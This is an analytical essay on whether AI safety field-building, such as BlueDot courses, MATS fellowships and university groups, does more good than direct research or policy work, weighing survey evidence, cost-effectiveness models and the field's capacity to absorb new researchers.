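# Does AI safety field-building do more good than direct research or policy work?

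## What field-building is and why it might multiply a person's impact

AI safety is the attempt to reduce the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe. People who want to help can do direct work, which is research or policy work such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or drafting a bill. They can also do field-building, which means recruiting, training, connecting and funding the people who will do direct work. Some funders call this capacity-building. Advocates of field-building think too few people choose it.

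The field is young and still small. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, counts a few dozen people working full time on these risks in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Later figures are higher: the training organisation BlueDot Impact gives about 2,000, and its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said "two to three thousand people" on its podcast in October 2026. These sources may define the field differently, so some of the increase may not be growth.

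Field-building covers a wide range of jobs. The main kinds, with one example of each:

- courses, such as BlueDot's free online classes in AI safety and AI governance
- fellowships, such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced research mentors for a few months
- student groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team
- events, such as The Curve, a conference on AI
- career advice, which is 80,000 Hours' own business
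- shared workspaces, such as Constellation in Berkeley, California
- public communication, such as the video channel AI in Context
- grantmaking, such as that of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025

The boundaries of field-building are blurry. 80,000 Hours counts managing technical researchers as field-building, and the Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* includes competitions and workshops for people who are already researchers.

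### The case as its advocates make it

One reason 80,000 Hours gives for choosing field-building is that it has worked before. 80,000 Hours credits some of the field's growth to the surge of public interest in AI but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruiting. It cites a Coefficient Giving survey in which most respondents named a field-building project among the main influences on their careers. Another reason is that the field needs skilled people. The best performers produce far more than their peers, and an employer's first choice is often much better than the second, so adding one strong candidate can matter a good deal. Some programmes also open new kinds of work, as the Tarbell Fellowship does by training journalists to cover AI.

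Another reason is that field-building is neglected. Kairos, which supports university groups, and Constellation estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds. IAPS, a policy research institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few from qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run it. The last reason is the multiplier effect. A person who helps ten others into good roles can claim a fraction of the credit for what all ten go on to do.

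The review acknowledges that field-building has career drawbacks. The work counts for less outside AI safety than a published paper or a job in a senator's office. It tends to be broad and shallow, leaves little to put in a portfolio, and comes with less mentoring from senior colleagues. The median technical job also pays more. Moving from direct work into field-building is easier than the reverse, which gives someone undecided a reason to try direct work early. The benefits 80,000 Hours lists are fast promotion in growing projects, a wide network, and social and entrepreneurial skills that it expects AI to be slow to automate.

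Its advice on who fits is loose because there is no standard role. It looks for versatility, enough technical knowledge to be credible to technical people, skill at mentoring, ease with strangers and, above all, sincere commitment to the cause. Experience of managing people or projects helps, since the field has many beginners and few experienced managers. Jake McKinnon, an adviser there, says, "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." But such people would be good at direct work too, so this doesn't help them much in choosing between the two. Someone can test their fit by facilitating a course or running a single event before leaving a job.

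The other main statement of the case comes from Asya Bergal, a funder on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025. In March 2026 she published a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, to correct what she saw as a mismatch between her team's enthusiasm for this work and the community's. When she joined in 2021, she split her time between technical and capacity-building grants. She later moved entirely to capacity-building because she judged it several times more impactful, perhaps ten. She adds that opportunities in technical grantmaking look much better now than they did then.

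Her boldest claim is that many of the "marginal hires" at larger technical and policy organisations could found a top capacity-building organisation, or join one early enough to set its strategy, and would have more impact by doing so. Her examples of these larger organisations include the technical lab Redwood Research, the policy institute GovAI, Anthropic's safety teams and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A marginal hire is the last person an organisation takes on and the one who adds least to its work, so the claim does not apply to METR's best researchers. It also compares an additional research post with a founder's post, and few field-building jobs involve founding an organisation.

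Bergal says she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work, and that people could make a variety of plausible cases. She relies on her own intuition and that of colleagues she asked. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that people underrate capacity-building and do too little of it, but he emphasises that people in direct work should give it more of their time, since he thinks the two complement each other. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, is glad of the work in general, but says he does not know how many marginal hires could found or steer such an organisation. He says those who could "should strongly consider doing so".

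These endorsements carry some weight because neither man builds capacity for a living and Redwood competes for the same people. The other supporters are closely connected. 80,000 Hours is a field-building organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, and its review cites both Bergal's post and Coefficient Giving's survey, so the two statements are best read as one argument.

### The argument in parts

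Bergal gives the simplest version. Suppose a person can spend a little time on direct work, or the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. Persuading the friend almost doubles the person's lifetime contribution. She calls this the naive case, and says that it depends on how good one's own direct work would have been and on how easily one can persuade people of similar talent. Spelled out fully, it needs more premises than that:

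1. A field-builder can reach a good number of people in the time available.
2. Some of those people enter the field who would otherwise have stayed out. This is the counterfactual effect: the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme.
3. The entrants do work of a quality not too far below what the field-builder would have done.
4. They add to the field's output. If an entrant takes a post that a similar person would have filled (displacement), the field gains little.
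5. They have enough working years left, before they quit or before the work stops mattering, to repay the time spent on them.
6. The programme's harms, such as bad advice or sending people into the wrong work, do not cancel the gain.

If all of these hold to a sufficient degree, field-building wins when

N × Δp × q × s × T − H > D

where N is the number of people reached, Δp the change in each one's chance of entering the field, q the quality of their work relative to one's own, s the share of entrants who displace nobody, T the working years each has left, H the harm, and D the direct work one would have done in the same time. Both sides are in years of one's own direct work.

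The benefit is a product, so one low term reduces all of it. A course that reaches thousands has no benefit if Δp is zero, and halving four of the terms divides the product by sixteen. In the example of the friend, N, q and s are one, Δp is close to one and H is zero, which is why the example is so convincing but does little to settle the question.

### Working through BlueDot's numbers

80,000 Hours illustrates the multiplier with BlueDot Impact. At the time of the review, BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom held full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of them only around 10% more likely to join the field, that equals nearly 100 careers. BlueDot then had seven staff, so this works out to about 14 careers per staff member.

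The 10% is an assumption, and it applies to the 1,000 who joined the field. If it is right, 14.3% of BlueDot's 7,000 students entered the field and about 12.9% would have done so anyway, so Δp is roughly 1.4 percentage points. That effect is modest and would be hard to detect. A count of alumni with jobs cannot reveal it, because the count doesn't show who would have found a job anyway. If the true figure were 1%, the 100 careers would fall to ten, or 1.4 per staff member.

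Counting staff is difficult. According to a footnote in the review, a full count would have to include the volunteers and contractors who lead discussion groups, as well as alumni who will later leave AI safety and alumni who have yet to enter it. The headcount has also changed. BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, according to its *About us* page, and at one point described itself as a five-person team. It now has 20 people. Seven people over five years would make 35 staff-years, or 70 if we allowed as much again for facilitators and former staff. But the staff have each given BlueDot a few years, not a whole career, so comparing 14 careers with one is unfair to field-building. It is sounder to compare the years of direct work gained with the years of staff time spent.

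The table below makes that comparison, assuming each entrant works for five years. That is short for a career but perhaps long for anyone who expects AI to take over research soon.

| Assumptions | Careers credited | Staff-years | Years of direct work gained per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% effect, seven staff for five years | 100 | 35 | 14 |
| 10% effect, facilitators and former staff included | 100 | 70 | 7 |
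| 10% effect, credit split among four programmes | 25 | 35 | 3.6 |
| 10% effect, entrants half as good, half of them displacing someone | 25 | 35 | 3.6 |
| 1% effect | 10 | 35 | 1.4 |
| 1% effect, facilitators and former staff included | 10 | 70 | 0.7 |
| 1% effect, facilitators included, credit split four ways | 2.5 | 70 | 0.2 |

A figure above one favours field-building if the staff member would otherwise have done a year of direct work. Under the most generous assumptions about the other terms, BlueDot breaks even with an effect of 0.7%, or seven careers. If entrants are half as good and half of them displace someone, it needs 2.8%. So the argument can hold even if any one term is much worse than assumed, but it fails if two or three are.

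Many entrants pass through several programmes, such as a student group, then a BlueDot course, then a fellowship. If all three were necessary, each has a counterfactual effect of one whole career, and adding those effects together counts the same career three times. Someone choosing a job can still count the whole career, because it would have been lost without their programme, but a funder estimating the return on the whole system of programmes has to divide the credit. The figure of 14 careers per head applies to the individual's choice, and it overstates the funder's return to the extent that programmes depend on each other.

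Averages also mislead because the next hire may add more or less than the average employee. Someone who joins BlueDot Impact today is its 21st hire, and it plans to reach 50 staff within a year. If output grows with the square root of staff, each new hire adds half the average, or 7 instead of 14. If it grows with the fourth root, each adds 3.6. Online courses could well follow this pattern, since a curriculum, once written, works as well for the ten-thousandth student as for the first. But where a programme turns away good applicants because it lacks someone to run it, as the IAPS story suggests, the next hire may add more than the average.

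The same logic applies to D, where it supports Bergal's argument. If a researcher turns down a job at METR and the runner-up would do it 80% as well, the researcher would have added only a fifth of the job's output, which is well below even the table's 1.4. It is disputable how often the runner-up is that good. 80,000 Hours says that the gap between first and second choice is often significant, which supports recruiting better candidates but weakens the case for telling first choices to leave. The shortage of applicants favours field-building in this comparison, because a field-building post may stay empty if a good person declines it.

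The formula also leaves out money, which could have paid for direct work. When it was a team of five, BlueDot Impact had raised $34 million since 2022. If it had spent all of that, the upper limit, and produced 100 careers, each would have cost $340,000, which is a bargain. If it had produced only ten, each would have cost $3.4 million, which is no longer a bargain.

### Early cost-effectiveness models

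The most detailed attempt to fill in such a formula is a 2023 set of models commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building. The models assess several programmes, including some of the Center's own. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers those for students, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers those for working machine-learning researchers.

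The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of 2,000 hours by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community, at peak productivity, working now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant the models multiply the type of researcher by ability, and then by the sum over 60 years of

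hours × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI

A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. The programme's benefit is the total QARYs with it minus the total without it. In the simplest worked example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme moves them from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness for the 58 years from graduation to retirement. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 for all ten, which is 58 QARYs per million dollars.

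With fuller inputs, the models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS (undergraduate summer course) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
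| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Direct funding: one scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Direct funding: one PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Taken at face value, the table does not favour field-building in general. Among the student programmes, stipends score higher than directly funding a scientist, the student group comes close, and the other two score far lower. The comparison is also harsher on the programmes than it appears, because the directly funded scientist in the models has ten times the average ability. A scientist of average ability would score about 17 per million dollars, and only Atlas would score lower.

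Timing matters more for training than for direct work. In the models, research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today. Together with adjustments for career productivity and people leaving AI, this discount divides the student group's score by about 20 and the stipends' score by about 50, while the score of the scientist who starts at once falls by only about a sixth. For anyone who thinks the important years are close, student programmes are worth even less.

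But the answer depends most on relevance. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that choosing between two plausible views about which topics matter could change the final impact by three orders of magnitude. The results for professionals depend on very small assumed shifts in what people study. For the prize, the model assumes that 2% of later research by participating scientists, professors and PhD students moves towards the favoured topic. For the social event, it counts anyone who stayed more than about five minutes as an attendee and assumes a slight change in that person's later research. On these assumptions, the $5,200 event produces more benefit than half a million dollars spent on an exceptional scientist. That result is hard to believe, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* describes asking practitioners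 for these estimates as "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". The paper recommends comparing participants' research records before and after with those of a control group.

The models also exclude policy work, and their formula has no term for displacement. They are useful for showing which assumptions the conclusion depends on. As in the BlueDot arithmetic, the result depends almost entirely on how much a programme changes what people would otherwise have done.

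One of the few later attempts is Sam Holton's estimate of the value of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on research projects. Holton converted the result into similar units by assuming that a new researcher contributes ten quality-adjusted, time-discounted years. At the 20% discount rate, an average scientist on a topic of standard relevance could produce at most about 4.5 QARYs, however long their career. Holton's assumption therefore implies better researchers, more relevant topics or a lower discount rate, and it more than doubles the estimated value of each recruit.

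### Direct work that also recruits

D has so far counted only direct work, but researchers also recruit people, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. An academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students. Drafting SB-1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, was policy work, but the bill also set off a wide public debate and was probably many policymakers' first contact with the subject. Research organisations run programmes too. GovAI took a record 74 people through its three-month fellowship in 2025, alongside its policy research. Of 329 people in the 2023 survey that Bergal reports, 37 named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, among their four main influences.

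This means field-building has to do more good to come out ahead, because the recruits a researcher attracts belong on the right-hand side of the inequality. How much more depends on the researcher. A well-known scientist who likes teaching may already have a larger multiplier than most programme staff, whereas 80,000 Hours notes that an academic who cares little for mentoring will develop hardly anyone. Bergal's claim is about the marginal hire at a large organisation, who is more likely to have few students and no public following, so the reply weakens her claim less than the general one.

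People can also combine field-building with direct research. MATS began as a part-time project by Stanford students, and it now has a field-building stream with BlueDot's chief executive as a mentor. Shlegeris compares MATS and Redwood as two philosophies of how to get more safety research done. He finds it very unclear which is better, though he thinks MATS "looks at the very least competitive". He encourages Redwood's staff to take part in capacity-building and intends to do a good deal of it himself. Researchers in that position have to decide how many hours a week to spend on other people's careers. A few hours with one promising student can pass the test in the formula even if a full-time move to field-building would fail it.

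## Do programmes change what people do with their careers?

Advocates' main evidence that programmes raise people's chance of entering the field (Δp in the formula) is a pair of surveys that Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Bergal describes the respondents as a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI labs, staff of technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising early-career people. One question asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career path, which could include personal ones such as "my partner".

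In 2023, 60% of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding. The table shows the four most common answers and three training programmes from further down the list.

| Influence | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
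| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, the online course that became BlueDot's | 5 | 2% |

Coefficient Giving found some of these people through the organisations it was evaluating, and people answering a funder's survey may think first of what it funds. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says her team tries to correct for them.

No correction can fix the choice of sample. Nearly everyone in it had already entered the field or was on the way in, so the survey measures the share of entrants who credit a student group. Δp is the share of group members who enter, minus the share who would have entered without the group. The 82 respondents would be 4% of members if student groups had 2,000 members in those years, but 0.4% if they had 20,000. The survey result would be 25% either way, and we still wouldn't know how many of the 82 would have entered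 anyway.

The survey is better evidence against the view that careers depend on accidents nobody could plan. If that were true, we would expect respondents to list more partners and fewer programmes. But the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started and, Bergal says, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism. It is therefore much stronger evidence for the student groups and career advice of that period than for today's fellowships and courses.

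### University groups

Bergal published nine personal stories alongside the survey, and three of them involve Harvard's AI safety community. Adam Kaufman joined the reading group of HAIST, Harvard's AI safety group, and made most of his close friends there. He talked to Buck Shlegeris at a retreat HAIST held with MAIA, its counterpart at MIT. He went on to MATS and now works at Redwood. Gabriel Wu began with a handful of students who met weekly to talk about existential risk, before Harvard had a formal group. He later directed HAIST and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Max Nadeau had worried about human-level AI since high school but didn't know anyone was working on the problem until he met the Harvard community. He now works on technical grants at Coefficient Giving.

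Bergal says that she cherry-picked these stories to some extent, and there is no count of HAIST or MAIA members who heard the same arguments and chose other careers, such as finance. The stories are more useful for showing how large an effect people mean when they credit a group. Kaufman thinks HAIST was "probably fairly counterfactual" for him. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance grants, guesses that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. That is a tenth of the five-year career assumed in the BlueDot table.

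Wu gives much of the credit to a few students who noticed him and kept telling him to apply for things. A group that works this way depends on who runs it, and those people graduate. Wu took over HAIST when his predecessors left. Kairos now supports more than 100 student organisers a semester, up from 15, and plans to fund regional organisers who each serve several groups, which should make each group less dependent on its current leaders.

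The friendships that make groups effective may also lead recruits to defer to the people around them. Kaufman says he probably needed to be among smart people who planned to do this work. Aric Floyd, who presents AI in Context, recalls that the organisers of a 2022 workshop spent so much on each attendee that it felt like "a big, costly signal" that he in particular should think about AI risk. Brewer, by contrast, became interested through long arguments with friends who already cared about the subject.

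A commenter under Bergal's post reports meeting dozens of people with experience in other good causes who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills. A reply points out that the field also needs operations staff, recruiters and communicators, and that impostor syndrome keeps many capable people out. It adds that Kairos has tried to word its decision emails to steer ill-suited applicants elsewhere without discouraging good ones. The reply addresses the concern about skills better than the concern about pressure. Coefficient Giving's surveys can't settle whether people are being pressured, because those who felt pushed and then left are largely missing from the sample.

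The closest thing to a count comes from Kairos, which in 2026 used an AI agent to look for past participants in all its programmes and then checked the results by hand. It found about 80 people in full-time roles at what it considers core AI safety organisations. Kairos thinks it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of them, partly because many had dealt with no other programme. But those people might have found another programme if Kairos had not existed. The figure of 80 also has to be judged against the total number of participants. SPAR, Kairos's remote research programme, expects to accept well over 500 people in its latest round alone.

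### What happens to MATS alumni

MATS publishes more about its alumni than most programmes do. In 2024 it reported on a survey of people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 people who replied (46%), 78% were doing alignment work, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. About 157 people had taken part in the programmes, so the true share could be as low as 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, or as high as 90% if all of them did. Among respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

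MATS also asked alumni what difference it had made, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS reported the two answers as one figure, so the 78% could include people who thought they would probably have published anyway. Some alumni said MATS had brought publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

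Later figures come with less detail. MATS told applicants in 2025 that 80% of those who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the area. It gave applicants for summer 2026 much the same figures, and did not explain its method either time. MATS reported less favourable results from a follow-up of 36 people who stayed on for the spring 2024 extension. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety and 17% had no job.

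The best evidence that MATS matters comes from alumni who founded organisations. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Timaeus, another research organisation, said that something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. One successful organisation may be worth dozens of ordinary placements, so the average alumnus could be a poor guide to the programme's value.

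For everyone else, the obvious alternative explanation is selection. A MATS organiser puts the acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. If a programme admits a smaller and stronger share of its applicants, its alumni will do better even if it teaches them nothing. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, notes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have come without a stipend, and argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but people might also be willing to come unpaid because they expect the programme to help them a great deal.

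Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied under Thomas-Walters's post that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and that it need not be the sole cause of their careers. This is a reasonable goal, but it affects how much work the programme can be credited with. If someone would have entered the field a year later anyway, MATS adds one year of work, which is a fifth of a five-year career.

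A newer alumni survey, from late 2025, appears in an unsigned set of analyses of MATS data (2026), on a site that names no publisher. The author seems to have had MATS's internal records, but the findings deserve less trust than those of a signed report. The survey was opt-in and had 123 respondents, and the author recommends treating it as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The text and tables are also inconsistent about where alumni work. The benefits that respondents named most often were research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A stronger CV and a reference help a person beat other applicants, which adds less to the field than skill does.

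### Comparing admitted applicants with near misses

A better test would compare the people a programme admitted with similar people it turned away. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an AI safety programme or randomised admission to one. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and the Horizon Fellowship, and found no comparison group at any of them. Those that discuss their counterfactual effect only ask participants about it. Only two give a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none set its outcome measures before a cohort began. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact, but it has not released them.

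Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design. A programme scores its applicants and admits those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike except that some got in, so if the share working in AI safety 18 months later is sharply higher just above it, the programme probably caused the difference. Most of the data already exist, since programmes hold the old scores and LinkedIn shows where people work.

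This depends on scores near the admission cutoff being close to noise. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores*, part of the unsigned MATS analyses, suggests that they are. It reports that application data explain less than 25% of the variance in the ratings mentors later gave fellows. The regressions give 8%, 34% and 26% for three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, so "at most about a third" would be more accurate. Even that is probably too high, because a regression on so few people picks up chance patterns. Five irrelevant predictors would explain about 9% of the variance among 57 fellows, more than the actual predictors did in the first cohort. In the same analysis, a coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors rated them, so part of what separated the admitted from the rejected had little to do with performance.

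These findings cover only people MATS admitted. Scores could predict much more across the whole applicant pool, which includes many weak applicants. They also predict other outcomes better. *Do application features predict post-program publications*, from the same site, shows that application data distinguished fellows who later published from those who did not with moderate success, though again in small samples. Any comparison of admitted and rejected applicants must therefore either focus on those near the admission cutoff or adjust for scores.

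Many near misses will apply again or join another fellowship, so the comparison would measure the effect of MATS over the next best option. That is useful to someone deciding whether to work at MATS, but it would give a funder an underestimate of what fellowships achieve as a whole. Rejection may also discourage people who would otherwise have persisted, which would inflate the estimate.

Sample size is another problem. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list, who would make a natural comparison group. If half of the waitlisted applicants end up in AI safety, the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 22 percentage points. With four cohorts of that size, it could detect effects of 11 points. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programmes for this reason.

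Kidd mostly objects to randomising. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so a weaker cohort could be a serious loss. Thomas-Walters answers that a retrospective study would not require changing any cohort. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised the harder objection that a study of borderline applicants would miss the strongest participants. The commenter estimated that the top three in a group of fifteen often matter more than the other twelve combined. When a different commenter asked about such outliers, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest people are also the most likely to enter the field on their own.

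Hobbhahn's career suggests that both sides are partly right. According to Bergal's summary, he had been preparing to work on AI safety for years and already had a research grant when he joined MATS, so he would almost certainly have entered the field without it. A study that counted only entry into the field would find that MATS had no effect on him, even though he says Apollo would not exist without MATS. A good near-miss study would settle whether MATS brings ordinary researchers into the field, but someone would have to examine its effect on founders case by case.

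### Cheap courses for large numbers

Unlike MATS, introductory courses spend little on each person, and their organisers expect to change few careers. BlueDot's best published data are on its 2022 alignment course, which had 342 participants and cost about £440 per participant. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 18 of them worked on AI safety when they applied, and 123 did by early 2024.

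Most of that rise can't be attributed to the course. BlueDot says that 85 of the 105 newcomers already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and claims only to have sped them up and made them more effective. The other 20 had not expressed that interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. Counting all 20 out of 342 gives an effect of 5.8 percentage points, about four times the 1.4 points implied by 80,000 Hours' illustration.

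The estimate still rests on BlueDot's reading of old application forms and a survey. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some people who had no plans to work on AI safety in January 2022 would have changed their minds without any course. BlueDot had 450 applications and made 342 offers, so it could have checked what the other 108 applicants went on to do. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, has since written that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic", as Thomas-Walters reports. BlueDot's current claim, that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months, is less informative because Thomas-Walters could find no definition of such a role and no explanation of how BlueDot arrived at the figure.

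An outside assessment of another programme produced a similar number. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), the source of Holton's estimate, Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 participants so that its results would not depend on who answered a survey. It then judged whether those who had moved into safety research would have done so anyway. It estimated that the camp turns 5–10% of participants into new researchers. On the strictest assumption, that the camp converted nobody who ignored the survey, the figure was 1.6%. These estimates are more credible than a programme's own, but they also depend on someone's judgement about what participants would have done without the camp.

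The closest randomised evidence comes from animal advocacy. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* (2021) describes trials by the charity Animal Advocacy Careers of its nine-week online course and one-hour advising call. The charity invited a random half of the applicants to each service and turned the other half away. Six months later, the invited applicants had changed more than the others in the ways the charity hoped on most measures, such as career plans, though their attitudes had hardly changed. The charity guessed that the call did slightly more for each person, but that the course was slightly better value because it cost about 30% as much per applicant. Only 42 of the 161 people invited to the course finished it.

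These results are shaky. More people dropped out of the control groups than the treated groups, so the people who remained in the two sets of groups may have differed from the start. Rethink Priorities, a research group, reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. A check of applicants' LinkedIn profiles, which avoids the drop-out problem, also gave promising results, but it was done only 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, and few people change careers that fast.

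Conferences have done no better in a controlled study, although 12% of Coefficient Giving's respondents named them. *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (Fodor and Tidmarsh, 2024) compared people who went to an effective altruism conference in Australia with people who did not, and found no change in behaviour six months later. But the study included just 78 people, and a commenter calculated that it had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it appeared to show, so its null result is very weak evidence against conferences.

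A course this cheap can be worth running even if its effect is tiny. BlueDot's 2022 course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20 people it says it recruited. If the true number was only two, each cost £75,000, which is roughly the lowest annual salary that Kairos now offers a generalist. A randomised trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to detect the larger effect, which is feasible for BlueDot because it has taught more than 7,000 people. Detecting the smaller effect would take about 100,000 in each group.

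## Can the field employ and supervise the people it trains?

A programme can change people's careers and still add little, if its graduates find no posts or take posts that others would have filled. How much it adds depends on the field's absorptive capacity, the number of newcomers it can employ, supervise and fund in a given period. Every junior post needs a qualified applicant, a manager with time to spare and a salary, so roughly

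posts filled = min(A, k × M, B / c)

where A is the number of qualified applicants, M the number of managers, k the juniors each can supervise, B the budget and c the cost of a post. Only the smallest term matters. Suppose a field has 200 qualified applicants, 20 managers who can each supervise four juniors, and money for 100 posts. It fills 80. Training 50 more applicants leaves it at 80, and so does another $10 million. One more manager takes it to 84. A founder who attracts both donors and managers can raise two terms at once.

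Even when the number of posts is fixed, extra applicants help somewhat because employers can choose from a larger pool. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 200 applicants is on average about a quarter of a standard deviation better than the best of 100. But employers can't observe ability directly, and if their judgements correlate 0.5 with later performance, the gain halves. Doubling the number of trainees therefore adds little unless the best people produce vastly more than the rest.

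### How the shortage moved

In 2021 and 2022 the field recruited heavily, with bootcamps, retreats and generously funded workshops. One workshop, Icecone, brought Ryan Kidd over from Australia. Kidd says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the experts and funders he met there put him in a position to expand MATS. Some of the money for this recruiting came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the recruits still wanted jobs after it collapsed in November 2022.

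Marius Hobbhahn, who was then hiring for Apollo Research, guessed in 2023 that there were between two and twenty capable people for every place. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high figure counted those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no firm method, and as the founder of a new organisation he was inclined to think the field needed more new organisations. He argued that they would also give junior researchers a chance to learn to mentor. His argument has held up least well on operations staff, whom he no longer worried about finding.

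Funding has since returned. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years' work. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, has 12 now and aims to have 18 by the end of the year. People who can spend money well are harder to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, reports that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and that they pass up promising projects for lack of time.

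### Too few supervisors

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Mentoring suffers when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, so organisations look for people who need almost no mentoring. They rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. A few larger organisations had enough managers to supervise more staff but couldn't get approval to hire them.

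AI tools are making it harder for juniors to find work. Interviewees said experienced engineers notice when an AI system has designed code badly, while beginners often accept the code and someone has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

Teichman's report is one interviewer's synthesis of impressions, and few of the interviews were about governance. MATS has an interest in finding that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs, but not in finding that employers struggle to take on juniors, so the second finding is easier to believe.

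Yet MATS has no trouble finding mentors. According to Kidd, it accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Supervising a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, and the mentor's organisation doesn't have to fund a salary. Fellowships can therefore keep growing long after employers can no longer absorb their graduates.

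Some of the shortage may come from poor matching. Zurek finds that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many still have unfilled places. She suspects that reviewers with thousands of applications and little time miss good candidates. Kairos is building a shared database of programme participants and job applicants to help organisations find candidates. Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many people, though participants would produce less research. Such measures would fill existing posts better but create few new ones.

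### Two thousand fellows in a small field

Kairos and Constellation expect programmes to train 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, about twice the thousand or so people whom 80,000 Hours counted in the field in 2025.

That comparison exaggerates the glut, because one person may take several fellowships. People commonly take SPAR (Kairos's remote programme) and then MATS. If people take two fellowships each on average, 2,250 places a year produce 1,125 new researchers. Jobs also open as the field grows and as people leave. The table assumes that 10% leave each year. It uses growth rates of 25%, which is Kidd's figure for the researchers MATS deploys, and 45%, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours' counts imply if the field had 50 people in 2017.

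| Fellowships per person | New people a year | Size of field | Growth | Posts opened | People per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 25% | 350 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 1,000 | 25% | 350 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 1,000 | 45% | 550 | 2.0 |
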